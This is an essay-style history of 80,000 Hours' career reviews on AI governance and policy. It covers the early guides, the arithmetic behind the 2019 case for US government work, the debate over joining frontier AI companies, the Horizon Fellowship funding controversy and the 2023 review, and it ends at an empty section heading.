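# 80,000 Hours' career review of AI governance and policy

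## 80,000 Hours and its early advice on AI policy, 2017 to 2021

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that began in Oxford in 2011 and advises people on choosing careers with a large social impact. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a full-time working life. The idea, Ariel Conn reported in the *Huffington Post*, was that anyone with that much time should think for quite a while about how to spend it. The organisation publishes long articles and a podcast, runs a job board and offers one-on-one advice. It says its website gets over a million visitors a year. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it described itself as a top entry point into that community.

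80,000 Hours' *Our donors* is the main public source on its funding. By January 2026 the organisation had received about £45 million, including over £20 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which first gave in 2017. No other donor on the list has given more than £2 million. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It started as a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was called Open Philanthropy until recently.

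80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It worries that companies are building more and more powerful systems, and that some future system may develop long-term goals nobody wanted. To pursue those goals, the system might seek power and undermine the safeguards meant to contain it. At the extreme, it might disempower humanity or cause human extinction. The organisation thinks the chance of this is high enough to take very seriously, though it does not claim to know that it will happen. In 2025 it turned its whole strategy towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all of what people can do). One reason it gave, in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), was that people could still influence the technology before laws and norms settled around it.

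Two lines of work address this worry. AI safety technical research is work on making AI systems themselves safe. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company rules and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. The older texts mostly call AI governance "AI policy and strategy", with "strategy" meaning big-picture questions, such as whether a few actors or many should hold advanced AI.

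### What a career review contains

A career review is 80,000 Hours' standard write-up of one career path. It sets out the case for the path, what the work involves, who is likely to do well, how to get in and which organisations to apply to. Recent reviews also list the drawbacks near the top.

80,000 Hours gives each of its AI policy reviews a rating and a "review status". The rating is "Recommended", which means that the career may be the best way for a person well suited to it to have a social impact. 80,000 Hours used the same sentence to explain the rating in 2021 and in its 2026 *AI policy in the US government*. The review status indicates how much work went into the judgement. The 2021 review is based on a "medium-depth investigation", while 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, also from 2026, is labelled "in-depth". The 2021 review doesn't give the number of hours or interviews behind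 its label, so readers have to take it on trust.

The advice depends a good deal on whether someone is "well suited" to a role. 80,000 Hours calls this personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a role compared with the others who might take it. It uses the term career capital for the skills, connections, credentials, character and savings that help a person have an impact later. A first job can be worth taking for its career capital even if it achieves little in itself, and the AI policy advice relies heavily on this point.

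### The 2017 guide and interview

80,000 Hours began publishing on AI policy careers in June 2017 with *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (Brundage, 2017), which explained how to enter a field that hardly existed. Miles Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington and was then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre for big-picture questions about humanity's prospects. One bibliography dates the guide to 7 June, but it was probably online slightly earlier, since Robert Wiblin called it "recently launched" on 6 June in the first episode of the organisation's podcast, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). 80,000 Hours has since edited the guide in places and now warns readers that it is probably out of date.

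Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and nonprofits make many of the decisions. The guide separated issues that society already faced, such as liability for driverless cars and algorithmic bias, from issues that would arise, or become much worse, only with far more advanced AI. Brundage guessed that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with advanced future systems. The case for entering the field was mostly that the stakes were large and few people were working on these future issues.

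Brundage conceded that a person who works on an existing problem can be surer that the problem is real and that the work is helping. The distinction between short-term and long-term problems was also not sharp, since advanced AI might arrive sooner than most people expected.

Brundage argued that governance would matter even if engineers learned to build safe systems, because someone still has to use the safe methods. Companies or countries that fear losing a race have a reason to neglect safety, especially if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. In the interview with Wiblin, Brundage sketched one possible remedy, in which developers would get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they submitted to safety monitoring. Brundage said this was not a worked-out proposal. Researchers had a better idea than a few years before of what they wanted to avoid,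 but they did not yet have anything a government could act on.

Brundage's guide for 80,000 Hours lists four roles: research, work inside government or industry, advocacy, and recruiting other people into the field. He put research ahead of advocacy for now because advocates had so few good proposals to promote, and he did not expect putting long-term policy into practice to become critical for years. He advised people who wanted to work in government to build career capital in the meantime, aim for senior and relevant posts, and be ready to move when power shifted. The guide also warns that newcomers could make an arms race more likely by promoting AI as a source of strategic advantage without saying enough about cooperation, or could discredit the whole subject with sensational or low-quality analysis.

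Wiblin said he often met very smart people who wanted to work on AI policy but had almost nowhere to apply. Brundage suggested casting a wide net, taking jobs in neighbouring fields and waiting for the field to grow, as technical safety research had a few years earlier. Wiblin also raised the risk that someone aiming for government could have a successful career and still end up in a congressional committee that turned out not to matter for AI. Brundage's only real suggestion for reducing this risk was to watch which institutions were gaining influence and move towards them.

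### Disentanglement research

A few months later, in 2017, an FHI staff member who managed its AI strategy programme and had handled much of its recruitment gave a blunter account of the jobs problem in an essay, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. The essay introduced the term "disentanglement research", which 80,000 Hours was still using four years later. This is work on questions so tangled and poorly defined that nobody yet knows which concepts or methods to apply to them. Someone good at it turns a vague worry, such as one about arms races, into narrower questions that an economist or a lawyer can study.

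The argument is that disentanglement first makes questions clear, ordinary research then answers them, and the answers point to policies. Only then can large numbers of people usefully push for those policies. On this account, the first step was holding up the rest in 2017. The author thought nobody knew, for example, whether a government should set up a national AI lab or impose strict liability for AI accidents. The author also thought guessing was dangerous because early choices are hard to undo, and people who have just lobbied for a law would struggle to get its exact opposite passed.

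Disentanglement was also very hard to recruit for. The only good predictor of talent the author had found was having already done it well, and the author's model was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. So most interested people, even extremely talented ones, would find little to do directly. The essay advised them to build skills, get into positions of influence (above all in the US federal government) and be ready to act quickly once the direction became clear.

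The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed". Its weak point seems to be the assumption that strategy must come before policy. Governments legislate when events press them to, and people who wait for the full strategic picture may find that others have already written the rules. Still, the essay explains an otherwise odd feature of 80,000 Hours' later advice, that a field with hardly any research jobs could need hundreds of people in government.

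### The 2021 review

*Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (Todd, 2021) turned the subject into a standard career review. Benjamin Todd posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 9 November 2021, as a link to the 80,000 Hours website. 80,000 Hours' archive lists a career review on the topic for October 2021, presumably the same text.

Todd started from the possibility that AI would transform society within a few decades, and named three challenges that technical research would not solve:

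- sharing the benefits of powerful AI broadly, so that its development does not harm humanity or concentrate power unduly;
- avoiding military competition or conflict that more powerful AI might make worse;
- getting the groups that develop AI to work together on safety features and actually put them in place.

The last of these is the racing problem that Brundage had described in 2017. On all three, Todd divided the work into research, which develops strategy and policy proposals, and implementation, which puts policy into practice. Todd rated these activities as important as the technical work and more neglected. This departed from Brundage's view that implementation could wait some years, although Todd too told newcomers to spend their first few years learning and meeting people rather than pushing a specific proposal. Todd's reason was the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many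 people can each act alone, the one who most overrates an idea is the most likely to act on it.

Todd pointed to jobs in AI companies' policy teams, think tanks, academic institutes, Chinese research bodies, party politics and the US government, which Todd thought would probably matter more than any other government in shaping AI. One example was Helen Toner, who had gone from consulting to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, then to Beijing to learn about AI in China, and then to the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Another was Ben Garfinkel, who had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and become acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that grew out of FHI.

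Todd estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and that only "a handful" worked on strategy, or on AI policy with a long-term perspective. Until recently, it had been very hard for would-be researchers to enter the field unless they fairly quickly became one of the top 30 or so people in it.

Todd gave no source for these numbers, and "a handful" is hard to reconcile with a top 30, unless the 30 included part-timers or people with a shorter-term focus. The numbers may also be older than the date on the page. Todd called CSET "a new think tank" in one passage and "a leading think tank" in another, which suggests that 80,000 Hours had assembled the text from material of different ages. The figures are best taken as an insider's impression of a very small field around 2020.

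Todd's reasoning about research was close to that of the 2017 essay. Nobody had formalised the key questions, so the field needed disentanglement research before other researchers could make progress. It also lacked mentors and open posts. Some organisations had begun to hire junior and mid-career staff as research assistants, analysts and fellows, and Todd guessed that posts would keep opening gradually and competition would stay fierce. The field's small size was an attraction for the very best researchers, because they could still help to found it.

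People who could not get a research post could keep building expertise and contribute once the field was more developed, or they could turn to policy positions, which in Todd's view "could absorb hundreds of people". Todd did not explain how he reached that number. Presumably, he reasoned that a new research institute needs money, senior staff and a set of questions before it can hire junior staff, whereas Congress, federal agencies and established think tanks already hire them every year and train them on the job, whether or not anyone has settled the strategy for advanced AI.

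However, Todd told readers to ask whether they had a reasonable chance at the top jobs. Government work called for patience with bureaucracy, skill with people, ideally US citizenship and no past that might cause trouble in a politically sensitive role. Research typically required the ability to get into a top-ten graduate school. Todd thought people would lose fairly little by choosing wrong, since most first steps also built career capital for other policy work or for earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

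The forecast about competition has held up well. GovAI's *Head of US Policy*, a more recent job advertisement, reports nearly 20,000 applications and more than 100 participants a year for the institute's fellowship. Applications take little effort to send, so the ratio probably exaggerates the difficulty for a strong candidate. Still, this one institute now takes far more fellows each year than the handful of researchers who once made up the whole field.

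All of this early advice came from a small circle. Toner commented on Brundage's guide and Garfinkel on the FHI essay, and Todd later presented both of their careers as models. An appendix to the guide includes advice from Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours' largest donor. People this close to the work were well placed to know where the openings were, but less well placed to judge whether a reader should want one.

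### The later texts

80,000 Hours has since published several texts with similar titles:

- January 2019, with a revision in July 2023: the US policy article, *Working in US AI policy*, an argument for building expertise for US government work. It first appeared as *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*.
- June 2023, with a revision in August 2024: the AI governance review, a rewrite that took over the web address of Todd's 2021 review. Its first title was "AI governance and coordination", as in the condensed version, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*; the present title is "AI governance and policy".
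- November 2025: the US landscape guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, on which American institutions offer the most influence.
- 2026: a set of narrower career reviews, among them *AI policy in the US government*, *Technical governance* and *AI policy and strategy research*.

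## The case for working in US AI policy, 2019 to 2023

In its US policy article of January 2019, 80,000 Hours argued at length that government could use hundreds of people who cared about advanced AI, a claim Todd later asserted in a single sentence. According to its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, its staff had talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and a range of researchers and outside advisers. 80,000 Hours also hired Niel Bowerman as an in-house specialist to help Americans enter the field.

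It isn't always clear which sentences in the July 2023 revision are old, but the announcement preserves the 2019 summary. By the time of the revision, 80,000 Hours had become more worried about AI but less sure about the career. It added "potentially catastrophic risks" to a sentence about long-term effects, changed "a chance" of little social impact to "a significant chance", and changed "room for hundreds of people" to "potentially room". Any passage that mentions Anthropic must also be later than 2019, since former OpenAI staff founded that company in 2021.

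### Four premises

The case starts with the US government's size and powers. It spends about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly the combined revenue of the world's 19 largest companies, and it can tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and require firms to prioritize its contracts. 80,000 Hours expected it to get involved in advanced AI because governments usually step in when a technology changes society quickly, and because the US military depends on a technological lead. The leading AI companies still had far more technical expertise than the military, so the case depended on what the government would do later.

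80,000 Hours also argued that one official can make a difference. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could name a case, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or moving billions to a better use. 80,000 Hours had not checked these stories, and concluded only that such officials feel influential. The officials thought most of the good they had done came from stopping policies that would have accidentally caused harm. An official can do that without an overall plan for AI, which nobody had in 2019.

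The third premise is that the government lacks AI expertise. Speakers had complained about this at every national security and technology conference 80,000 Hours attended. 80,000 Hours conceded that much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers and other technical specialists. It also said that few people in government were thinking about catastrophic risks from AI. That may well have been true, but it doesn't follow that anyone in government wanted to hire people to do so.

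Finally, government experience keeps other options open. Someone who never works on AI policy could work on pandemics or on preventing a war between great powers, or leave government with skills that other employers value. The case depends heavily on this premise because 80,000 Hours expected most entrants to have little effect on AI.

### Budgets, promotions and the figure of 200

To roughly estimate an official's influence, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget (the part Congress sets each year) by the number of people at different levels. The text gives this budget as $1.2 trillion, but the printed results match only $1.7 trillion, a 2022 figure that appears in a note. Presumably someone updated the table in 2023 but not the text.

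| Group | People | Budget per person, as printed ($1.7 trillion) | Budget per person at $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

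80,000 Hours called the method "more of an upper bound" on average influence because it counts the same dollar in every row. Each row gives the most influence a group's members could have on average if everyone outside the group had none. For example, political appointees could control $425 million each only if nobody below them controlled anything. 80,000 Hours guessed that the method overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior people. That makes sense for the top row, where a new clerk and a cabinet secretary are both assigned $700,000 of influence. But the method can't understate the influence of the average appointee, because 4,000 appointees can't control more than the whole budget.

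The table makes it plausible that some officials have a lot of influence, but it provides little evidence about their influence over AI. According to a note in the article, very few of the 4,000 appointed posts have anything to do with AI. Some of the most useful actions, such as negotiating an agreement not to race, would also cost almost nothing.

80,000 Hours next estimated the odds of reaching the Senior Executive Service (SES), the layer of officials just below political appointees. In its "very simplistic model", only Washington employees get SES posts, and the average Washington employee spends 6% of their career in one. That share should equal the number of senior posts divided by the number of employees. The article's own headcounts of 7,000 SES posts and 370,000 staff give 1.9%. Using the table's figure of 12,000, which includes political appointees, gives 3.2%. The notes don't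 show how 80,000 Hours calculated the 6%. One guess is that the model left out clerical and support staff, since a pool of about 117,000 employees would produce that figure.

The discrepancy matters less than it seems. Nobody spends a whole career in the SES, so the chance of ever getting in must be higher than the average share of a career spent there. If those who get in stay for a quarter of their careers, an average share of 1.9% implies about an 8% chance of getting in, and 3.2% implies about 13%.

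80,000 Hours thought its readers would have better odds than average, especially those who could get into a top law or policy school. For the Senior Executive Service, it had no data on this, only conventional wisdom in Washington. It had separately estimated that Harvard and Yale law graduates who tried to get elected to Congress had a 1 in 8 to 1 in 12 chance of succeeding, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staffers.

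A 10% chance of reaching a senior role is therefore a reasonable estimate, and the claim about hundreds of people is based on it. 80,000 Hours expected at least 20 senior offices to be involved with advanced AI and wanted at least 20 senior people who understood it. If one entrant in ten reaches a senior role, 20 senior people would require 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 entrants. At 5% it would take 400, and at 20% it would take 100.

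This calculation leaves out how long people hold senior posts. If 200 people join over the years, and the 20 who succeed each hold a senior post for a quarter of their career, only about five will hold one at any moment. Keeping 20 offices staffed at once would take about 800 entrants, or fewer if many of them reached senior posts at around the same time. But people below the senior level can do useful work too, and 80,000 Hours noted that each extra person adds less as the field fills up. The figure of 200 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

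### Why most entrants may have little impact

80,000 Hours expected that, in the median case, "individuals working on AI policy will have little social impact". An official has to be in the right office when a decision comes up to have much impact. Parts of government fight over who handles what, and promotion is slow, so a person could spend fifteen years reaching an office that turns out to be irrelevant. As a partial remedy, 80,000 Hours suggested becoming someone whom other offices consult anyway.

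80,000 Hours thought that even someone in the right office might not know how to use their influence well, except perhaps to block obviously bad ideas, because government decisions involve so many factors. It also wasn't sure that concern for the long-term future would lead someone to make better decisions than an ordinary talented official.

International coordination has a poor record. Countries have negotiated over carbon emissions for about three decades, but global emissions have kept rising. The Montreal Protocol did cut the gases that destroy the ozone layer, but those gases were cheaper to replace and mattered less to the economy. 80,000 Hours thought AI might be easier than climate change if only a few actors could build the most advanced systems, and harder if being ahead were very valuable. It added that an extra official contributes little if countries would reach agreement anyway,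 and that the work is most valuable when the problem is only just solvable.

The last doubt is whether AI will bring critical junctures that people can steer. Political scientists use the term for moments when a choice sends events down a path that is hard to leave later. For AI, one might be a brief chance to set up a better international order, or the point at which a dictatorship gains the means to make itself permanent. An official with influence at such a moment could have lasting effects. But AI might arrive too gradually for such a moment to occur, or people might be unable to steer it when it does. 80,000 Hours gave the example of the industrial revolution. It was plausibly a critical juncture, but a smart, motivated person living through it would probably have struggled to make it go better in the long run.

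80,000 Hours recommended the path anyway because of its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Suppose five things must all go right for someone to have a large effect (timing, foresight, high stakes, a solvable problem and a critical juncture), each with an independent 50% chance. About 1 person in 32 would then succeed, and the rest would have almost no effect. If success is worth 1,000 units, the average is about 31. A safer job that reliably produces 10 units is worse on average, even though 97% of people would do more good by taking it.

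These numbers are invented, but 80,000 Hours gave no figure for the size of a success, and its recommendation depends on that size being enormous and on influence being mostly good. If people in those rare positions were about as likely to make things worse as better, the average impact could be close to zero.

A note in the article cites a median expert estimate of 122 years until all human jobs are automated. On that timescale, a young official could spend decades working towards the Senior Executive Service (SES) before the big decisions had to be made. Now that 80,000 Hours organises its work around AGI, a plan that takes twenty years to succeed looks much weaker, and quicker routes to influence look better.

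### Whether to start at an AI company

One quicker route was to start outside government. 80,000 Hours generally preferred an AI policy job at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI to a similarly senior one in Washington. It thought the companies mattered more to AI in the short run and had fewer senior people, so each senior person had more influence. An employee would also learn more about AI, would be less likely to spend years on unrelated issues to get promoted, and could probably move into government later. It held this view even though it thought government work was more neglected.

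A month before that revision, 80,000 Hours had already published a more cautious version of its review of working at these companies. In June 2023, it wrote that "many roles" had high potential to reduce risk, and it counted the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as an advantage. In the August 2024 update of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours changed "many" to "some" and added that changing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Arden Koehler (2024) of 80,000 Hours explained that the organisation had become more concerned because of events over the intervening year. OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, several senior safety staff had quit, and the company had used financial incentives to stop leavers from criticising it.

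The main argument against joining a frontier AI company is that most jobs there, including those in marketing and human resources, help it build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make such systems safe. Even safety research can have this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the field. Still, 80,000 Hours guessed that much safety research reduces risk overall, and it made an exception for jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risks, including some in governance.

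80,000 Hours took two counterarguments seriously. A slowdown now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. It might also be better for an unusually careful company to lead than for a careless one. 80,000 Hours was less convinced by the argument that someone else would take the job anyway. Companies try to hire the best candidate, so the person they choose will probably do the work better than the runner-up would, which is bad if the work is harmful.

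80,000 Hours' verdict was "it's complicated". In *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, it reported that the experts it had surveyed disagreed a lot, even when they had similar views of the risks.

The 2024 review makes two smaller points about policy jobs. Governance staff at a company help shape rules for their own employer and its competitors, which is a conflict of interest. Governments and independent evaluators may also distrust people who have worked at an AI company, especially if they still own shares. This weakens the assumption that moving into government would be easy. The US policy article still states the old preference, so readers get different advice depending on which page they open. 80,000 Hours' 2026 research review says that governance research at a company may offer real influence, but warns that working there may help advance AI capabilities.

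By autumn 2026, company staff were having this argument in public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) described leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

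In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged safety-minded staff to quit. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But in his view their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also described his own years of motivated reasoning, when he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. 80,000 Hours had warned in 2024 that colleagues and high pay could bias people's thinking in this way. Bengio has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and the essay is partly meant to recruit for it and similar groups.

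In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) argued that such staff are not obliged to quit ("SURA" stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Alexander supports a global pause but wants a backup plan in case governments can't agree on one. In that plan, careful companies get ahead, stop together for as long as their lead lasts, and spend that time on safety research with very advanced systems. This requires strong safety teams, which resignations would weaken. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that quitting while raising the alarm works. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) thought the backup plan amounted in practice to racing ahead because "we are the good guys".

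The disagreement is mostly about whether a global pause is achievable and whether a company that got ahead would use its lead to work on safety. It concerns researchers more than policy staff. For someone who wants to end up in government, the case for starting at a company looks weaker than it did in 2023, because moving from a company to government may be harder than 80,000 Hours assumed and there are now many more places outside the companies to learn about AI.

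### Fellowships and the charge of donor influence

Another way to avoid slow promotion is a fellowship that comes with a government job. 80,000 Hours ranked such fellowships second among its routes in, behind a job at a top AI company. It advised against entry-level jobs in federal agencies because it is very difficult to rise from them, whereas fellows get training, funding, contacts and first-hand policy experience.

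The AAAS fellowship is for people with science doctorates or engineering master's degrees, TechCongress is for mid-career technologists, and the Presidential Management Fellowship was for recent graduates with advanced degrees. 80,000 Hours still recommends all three in its 2026 research review, although President Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellowship in February 2025.

The most controversial scheme on 80,000 Hours' list is the Horizon Fellowship. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023), the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then about a year old, trained people with technical expertise and helped them find one- or two-year placements. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (*How a billionaire-backed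 network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). He charged that this network was pushing policymakers to prioritize the risk of an AI apocalypse, which could draw attention away from other concerns and benefit AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023) went further, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

The AI researcher Deborah Raji explained that requiring a licence to build advanced AI might entrench the companies, because only a few large firms would be able to meet the conditions. The New American, a right-wing magazine, relayed this criticism along with a reply from Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy. Levine said that Horizon was a separate organisation, and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon's founders had first run the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until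 they could set up their own legal entity and pay the salaries directly.

This answers the charge that a donor was choosing congressional staff, but not the broader charge that it was influencing policy. A donor can do that by deciding which kind of fellowship to fund, without choosing any of the fellows. Open Philanthropy also has ties to AI companies. 80,000 Hours discloses that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

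It is much less clear that the network was working for the companies. Louise Matsakis reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) that some of the new groups linked to effective altruism wanted limits on developing advanced models, which would restrict the leading companies first. However, 80,000 Hours itself had listed licensing as a promising policy to work on.

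The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* includes a simpler objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Applied strictly, this standard would keep Horizon's fellows out of AI policy altogether, since Open Philanthropy had views on most of it. A milder one would require offices to disclose who pays their fellows.

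80,000 Hours could itself do more to disclose connections relevant to its recommendations. It thanks Remco Zwetsloot, the head of Horizon, among others, for comments on the US policy article. It mentions its own funding from Open Philanthropy in a note to the article, but not beside its recommendation of the Horizon Fellowship.

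## The career review as rewritten in 2023 and revised in 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Interest in regulating AI grew quickly, as did public discussion of systems that people might not be able to control. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours replaced Todd's 2021 review with Cody Fenwick's *AI governance and policy* (2023). The title originally had "coordination" instead of "policy". It had changed by 28 March 2024, when 80,000 Hours released an audio reading, Fenwick's *AI governance and policy (Article)* (2024), and may have changed when 80,000 Hours updated the review that February.

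The new attention could have been a reason to work on something else, since 80,000 Hours usually favours problems that few people work on. 80,000 Hours replied that policymakers had also become more open to regulating AI, and that much of the attention might go to less important risks. This is reasonable, but it depends on whether the chance of getting a good policy adopted grew faster than the field. If the number of people in the field doubles and each one's contribution halves as a result, that chance has to more than double before the career becomes a better choice. 80,000 Hours didn't try to estimate how much either had grown.

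Markus Anderljung of GovAI told 80,000 Hours in a podcast interview that AI governance was "becoming real". Governments and companies were already acting, so more of the work was figuring out what a good version of a given measure would look like. But 80,000 Hours still warned that there was "no roadmap". Many existing proposals were not yet in a form that a government could put into practice, and the best ideas might still be missing.

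80,000 Hours gave six examples of what AI governance could aim for:

- keeping anyone from deploying a system that directly threatens a catastrophe;
- limiting AI's effect on other dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons;
- bringing AI into the economy and society with limited harm and to everyone's advantage;
- reducing the risk of a race between countries or between companies;
- giving the leading developers reasons to cooperate and to care about safety;
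- slowing development if it is likely to outpace our ability to keep AI safe.

These aims can conflict. A government that slows its own companies may worry that a rival country will overtake them, so slowing down is much easier if countries have already agreed not to race.

### Six kinds of work

80,000 Hours expected the US federal government to matter more than any other, because it has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over important parts of the chip supply chain. People in government can write laws and regulations, enforce them, negotiate with other countries or decide what to fund. Someone who can't start in an AI role can take another post and work on "getting visibility", which means meeting the people who handle AI, getting into their meetings and becoming the person they ask about some neglected part of the subject.

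80,000 Hours described three ways a government career can go. One is to join at a fairly low level and climb the ranks, perhaps moving between agencies. Another is to specialise in AI and move between government, think tanks, companies and universities. Specialists find it harder to become senior, but their expertise can make up for that. The third is to enter government without a long-term plan, for a chance to do something useful at once, such as leading an important commission. 80,000 Hours advised against planning a career around such an opening, which makes sense because nobody can predict when one will appear. For people who expect powerful AI soon, specialising looks better than slowly climbing the ranks.

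Researchers develop policy proposals, but in 2023 few proposals were ready for a government to adopt, and 80,000 Hours called for more people to work on them. Researchers can also check whether a proposed law is legally feasible, survey public opinion, study how to regulate computing power, or forecast AI progress, as the research group Epoch AI does. 80,000 Hours thought it could be very valuable for tenured academics to move into the field, partly because their position gives them credibility. It was less keen on newcomers taking an ordinary academic route in the vague hope of eventually doing important work, but thought a specific programme with the right mentors could be worthwhile.

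However, several experts had warned 80,000 Hours that a lot of research on AI governance might prove useless. 80,000 Hours didn't report their reasons, but a plausible one is that a paper only has an effect if someone in a position to act reads it in time, and both the technology and the politics change quickly. 80,000 Hours told researchers to ask policy practitioners and technical experts what kind of contribution they could make. By 2026, it thought implementation was often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas, because someone has to draft language that holds up and steer it through several agencies. If that's right, researchers should probably ask early whether their work would help whoever does the drafting.

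Board members and executives at AI companies can influence how much their company puts profit ahead of other aims. Policy staff can study how a system might cause harm, develop internal rules, and build support for tighter security or outside testing. They also deal with regulators and help the company comply with the law. 80,000 Hours hoped in 2023 that companies would cooperate on safety, since many industry leaders had called for regulation, but it expected commercial pressure to hinder cooperation. By August 2024, it saw clear efforts from industry to resist policies meant to reduce risk.

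Advocates try to shift public debate, while lobbyists press officials for particular measures. 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in June 2023 because there was no large public movement to regulate AI. It saw a choice between working with AI companies, which may understand the technology best, and working for independent groups, which can ask for things that would cost the companies money. Someone with strong ties to a company may find it hard to conclude that the company should stop building more powerful models, let alone campaign for it. 80,000 Hours also warned that advocacy can backfire by alienating people, polarising opinion or spreading mistakes that discredit other advocates.

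Auditors and evaluators check what companies have built and whether they follow the rules. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before release. The companies took part voluntarily, but 80,000 Hours thought that governments might later make such tests compulsory and rely on outsiders to run them, because regulators often lack the expertise. Auditors might also look at a company's computing power, security practices and training data. There were few such jobs in 2023, so readers had to learn the skills before there was much demand for them. Doing so looks more worthwhile now that Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of large developers.

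For international work, 80,000 Hours was most interested in China, whose government and technology companies were major players in AI. People with the right background could help build trust and make a conflict with the US less likely. It thought work in other governments generally had less impact, but could complement work in the US. The EU's privacy law had changed how companies behaved far beyond Europe, and its AI rules might do the same, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Britain had just announced a taskforce on AI models, which later became the UK AI Security Institute, and 80,000 Hours thought its example might encourage American officials. The US announced its own safety institute later that year, though the British example may not have been the cause.

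### Building skills and testing fit

80,000 Hours advised people early in their careers not to aim for one specific job, however important it looked. It wasn't clear in 2023 which US agencies would matter most for AI five years later. It is safer to build skills and contacts that are useful in several places, and people can move between the six kinds of work as openings appear.

The field needs both technical and policy knowledge, and 80,000 Hours expected most people to start with one and keep learning about the other. Politicians deal with so many subjects that they have to rely on experts for the technical ones. Even people with only a bachelor's degree in computer science often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. Most jobs there have no specific degree requirement, although a master's, a law degree or a PhD helps people rise in the federal bureaucracy. Technical people may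 need to get better at writing, networking and working with colleagues who see the world very differently. 80,000 Hours had heard that success in Washington didn't depend mainly on merit, and it advised readers who would be uncomfortable with that culture to consider other paths. Non-citizens can't get the security clearance that key national security jobs require.

People can test whether they would be good at the work before committing to it, for example by doing an internship, taking a machine learning course or talking to someone in the job. 80,000 Hours also recommended applying for many posts, because seeing how far an application gets is more informative than guessing. Someone who applies widely for research posts and gets no promising offers and little encouragement should take that as a sign to look elsewhere. A single rejection is weaker evidence, because the field is so competitive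 that GovAI's fellowship, for example, must turn away plenty of people who would do well. Reaching the final round of several competitions would be much stronger evidence that someone is suited to the work than one such rejection is that they aren't.

Independent research is another test. A newcomer can respond to existing work or look into a neglected question, then ask people in the field for feedback. 80,000 Hours thought this could make sense for "maybe a month or a bit longer", but rarely for much more than that without funding or very encouraging feedback. A month is too short to develop a serious policy proposal, but it's probably long enough to find out whether anyone wants to read more. Some people do their best work in a team, so a disappointing month of working alone doesn't prove that they are bad at research.

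Some people 80,000 Hours advised went into policy, burned out and moved on. Congressional offices and senior executive posts often involve stress and long hours, while think tanks and junior agency roles are calmer. Progress can be slow everywhere, and the pay is usually lower than for comparable work outside government. But many people in policy find the work meaningful and varied.

### How well-meant work can do harm

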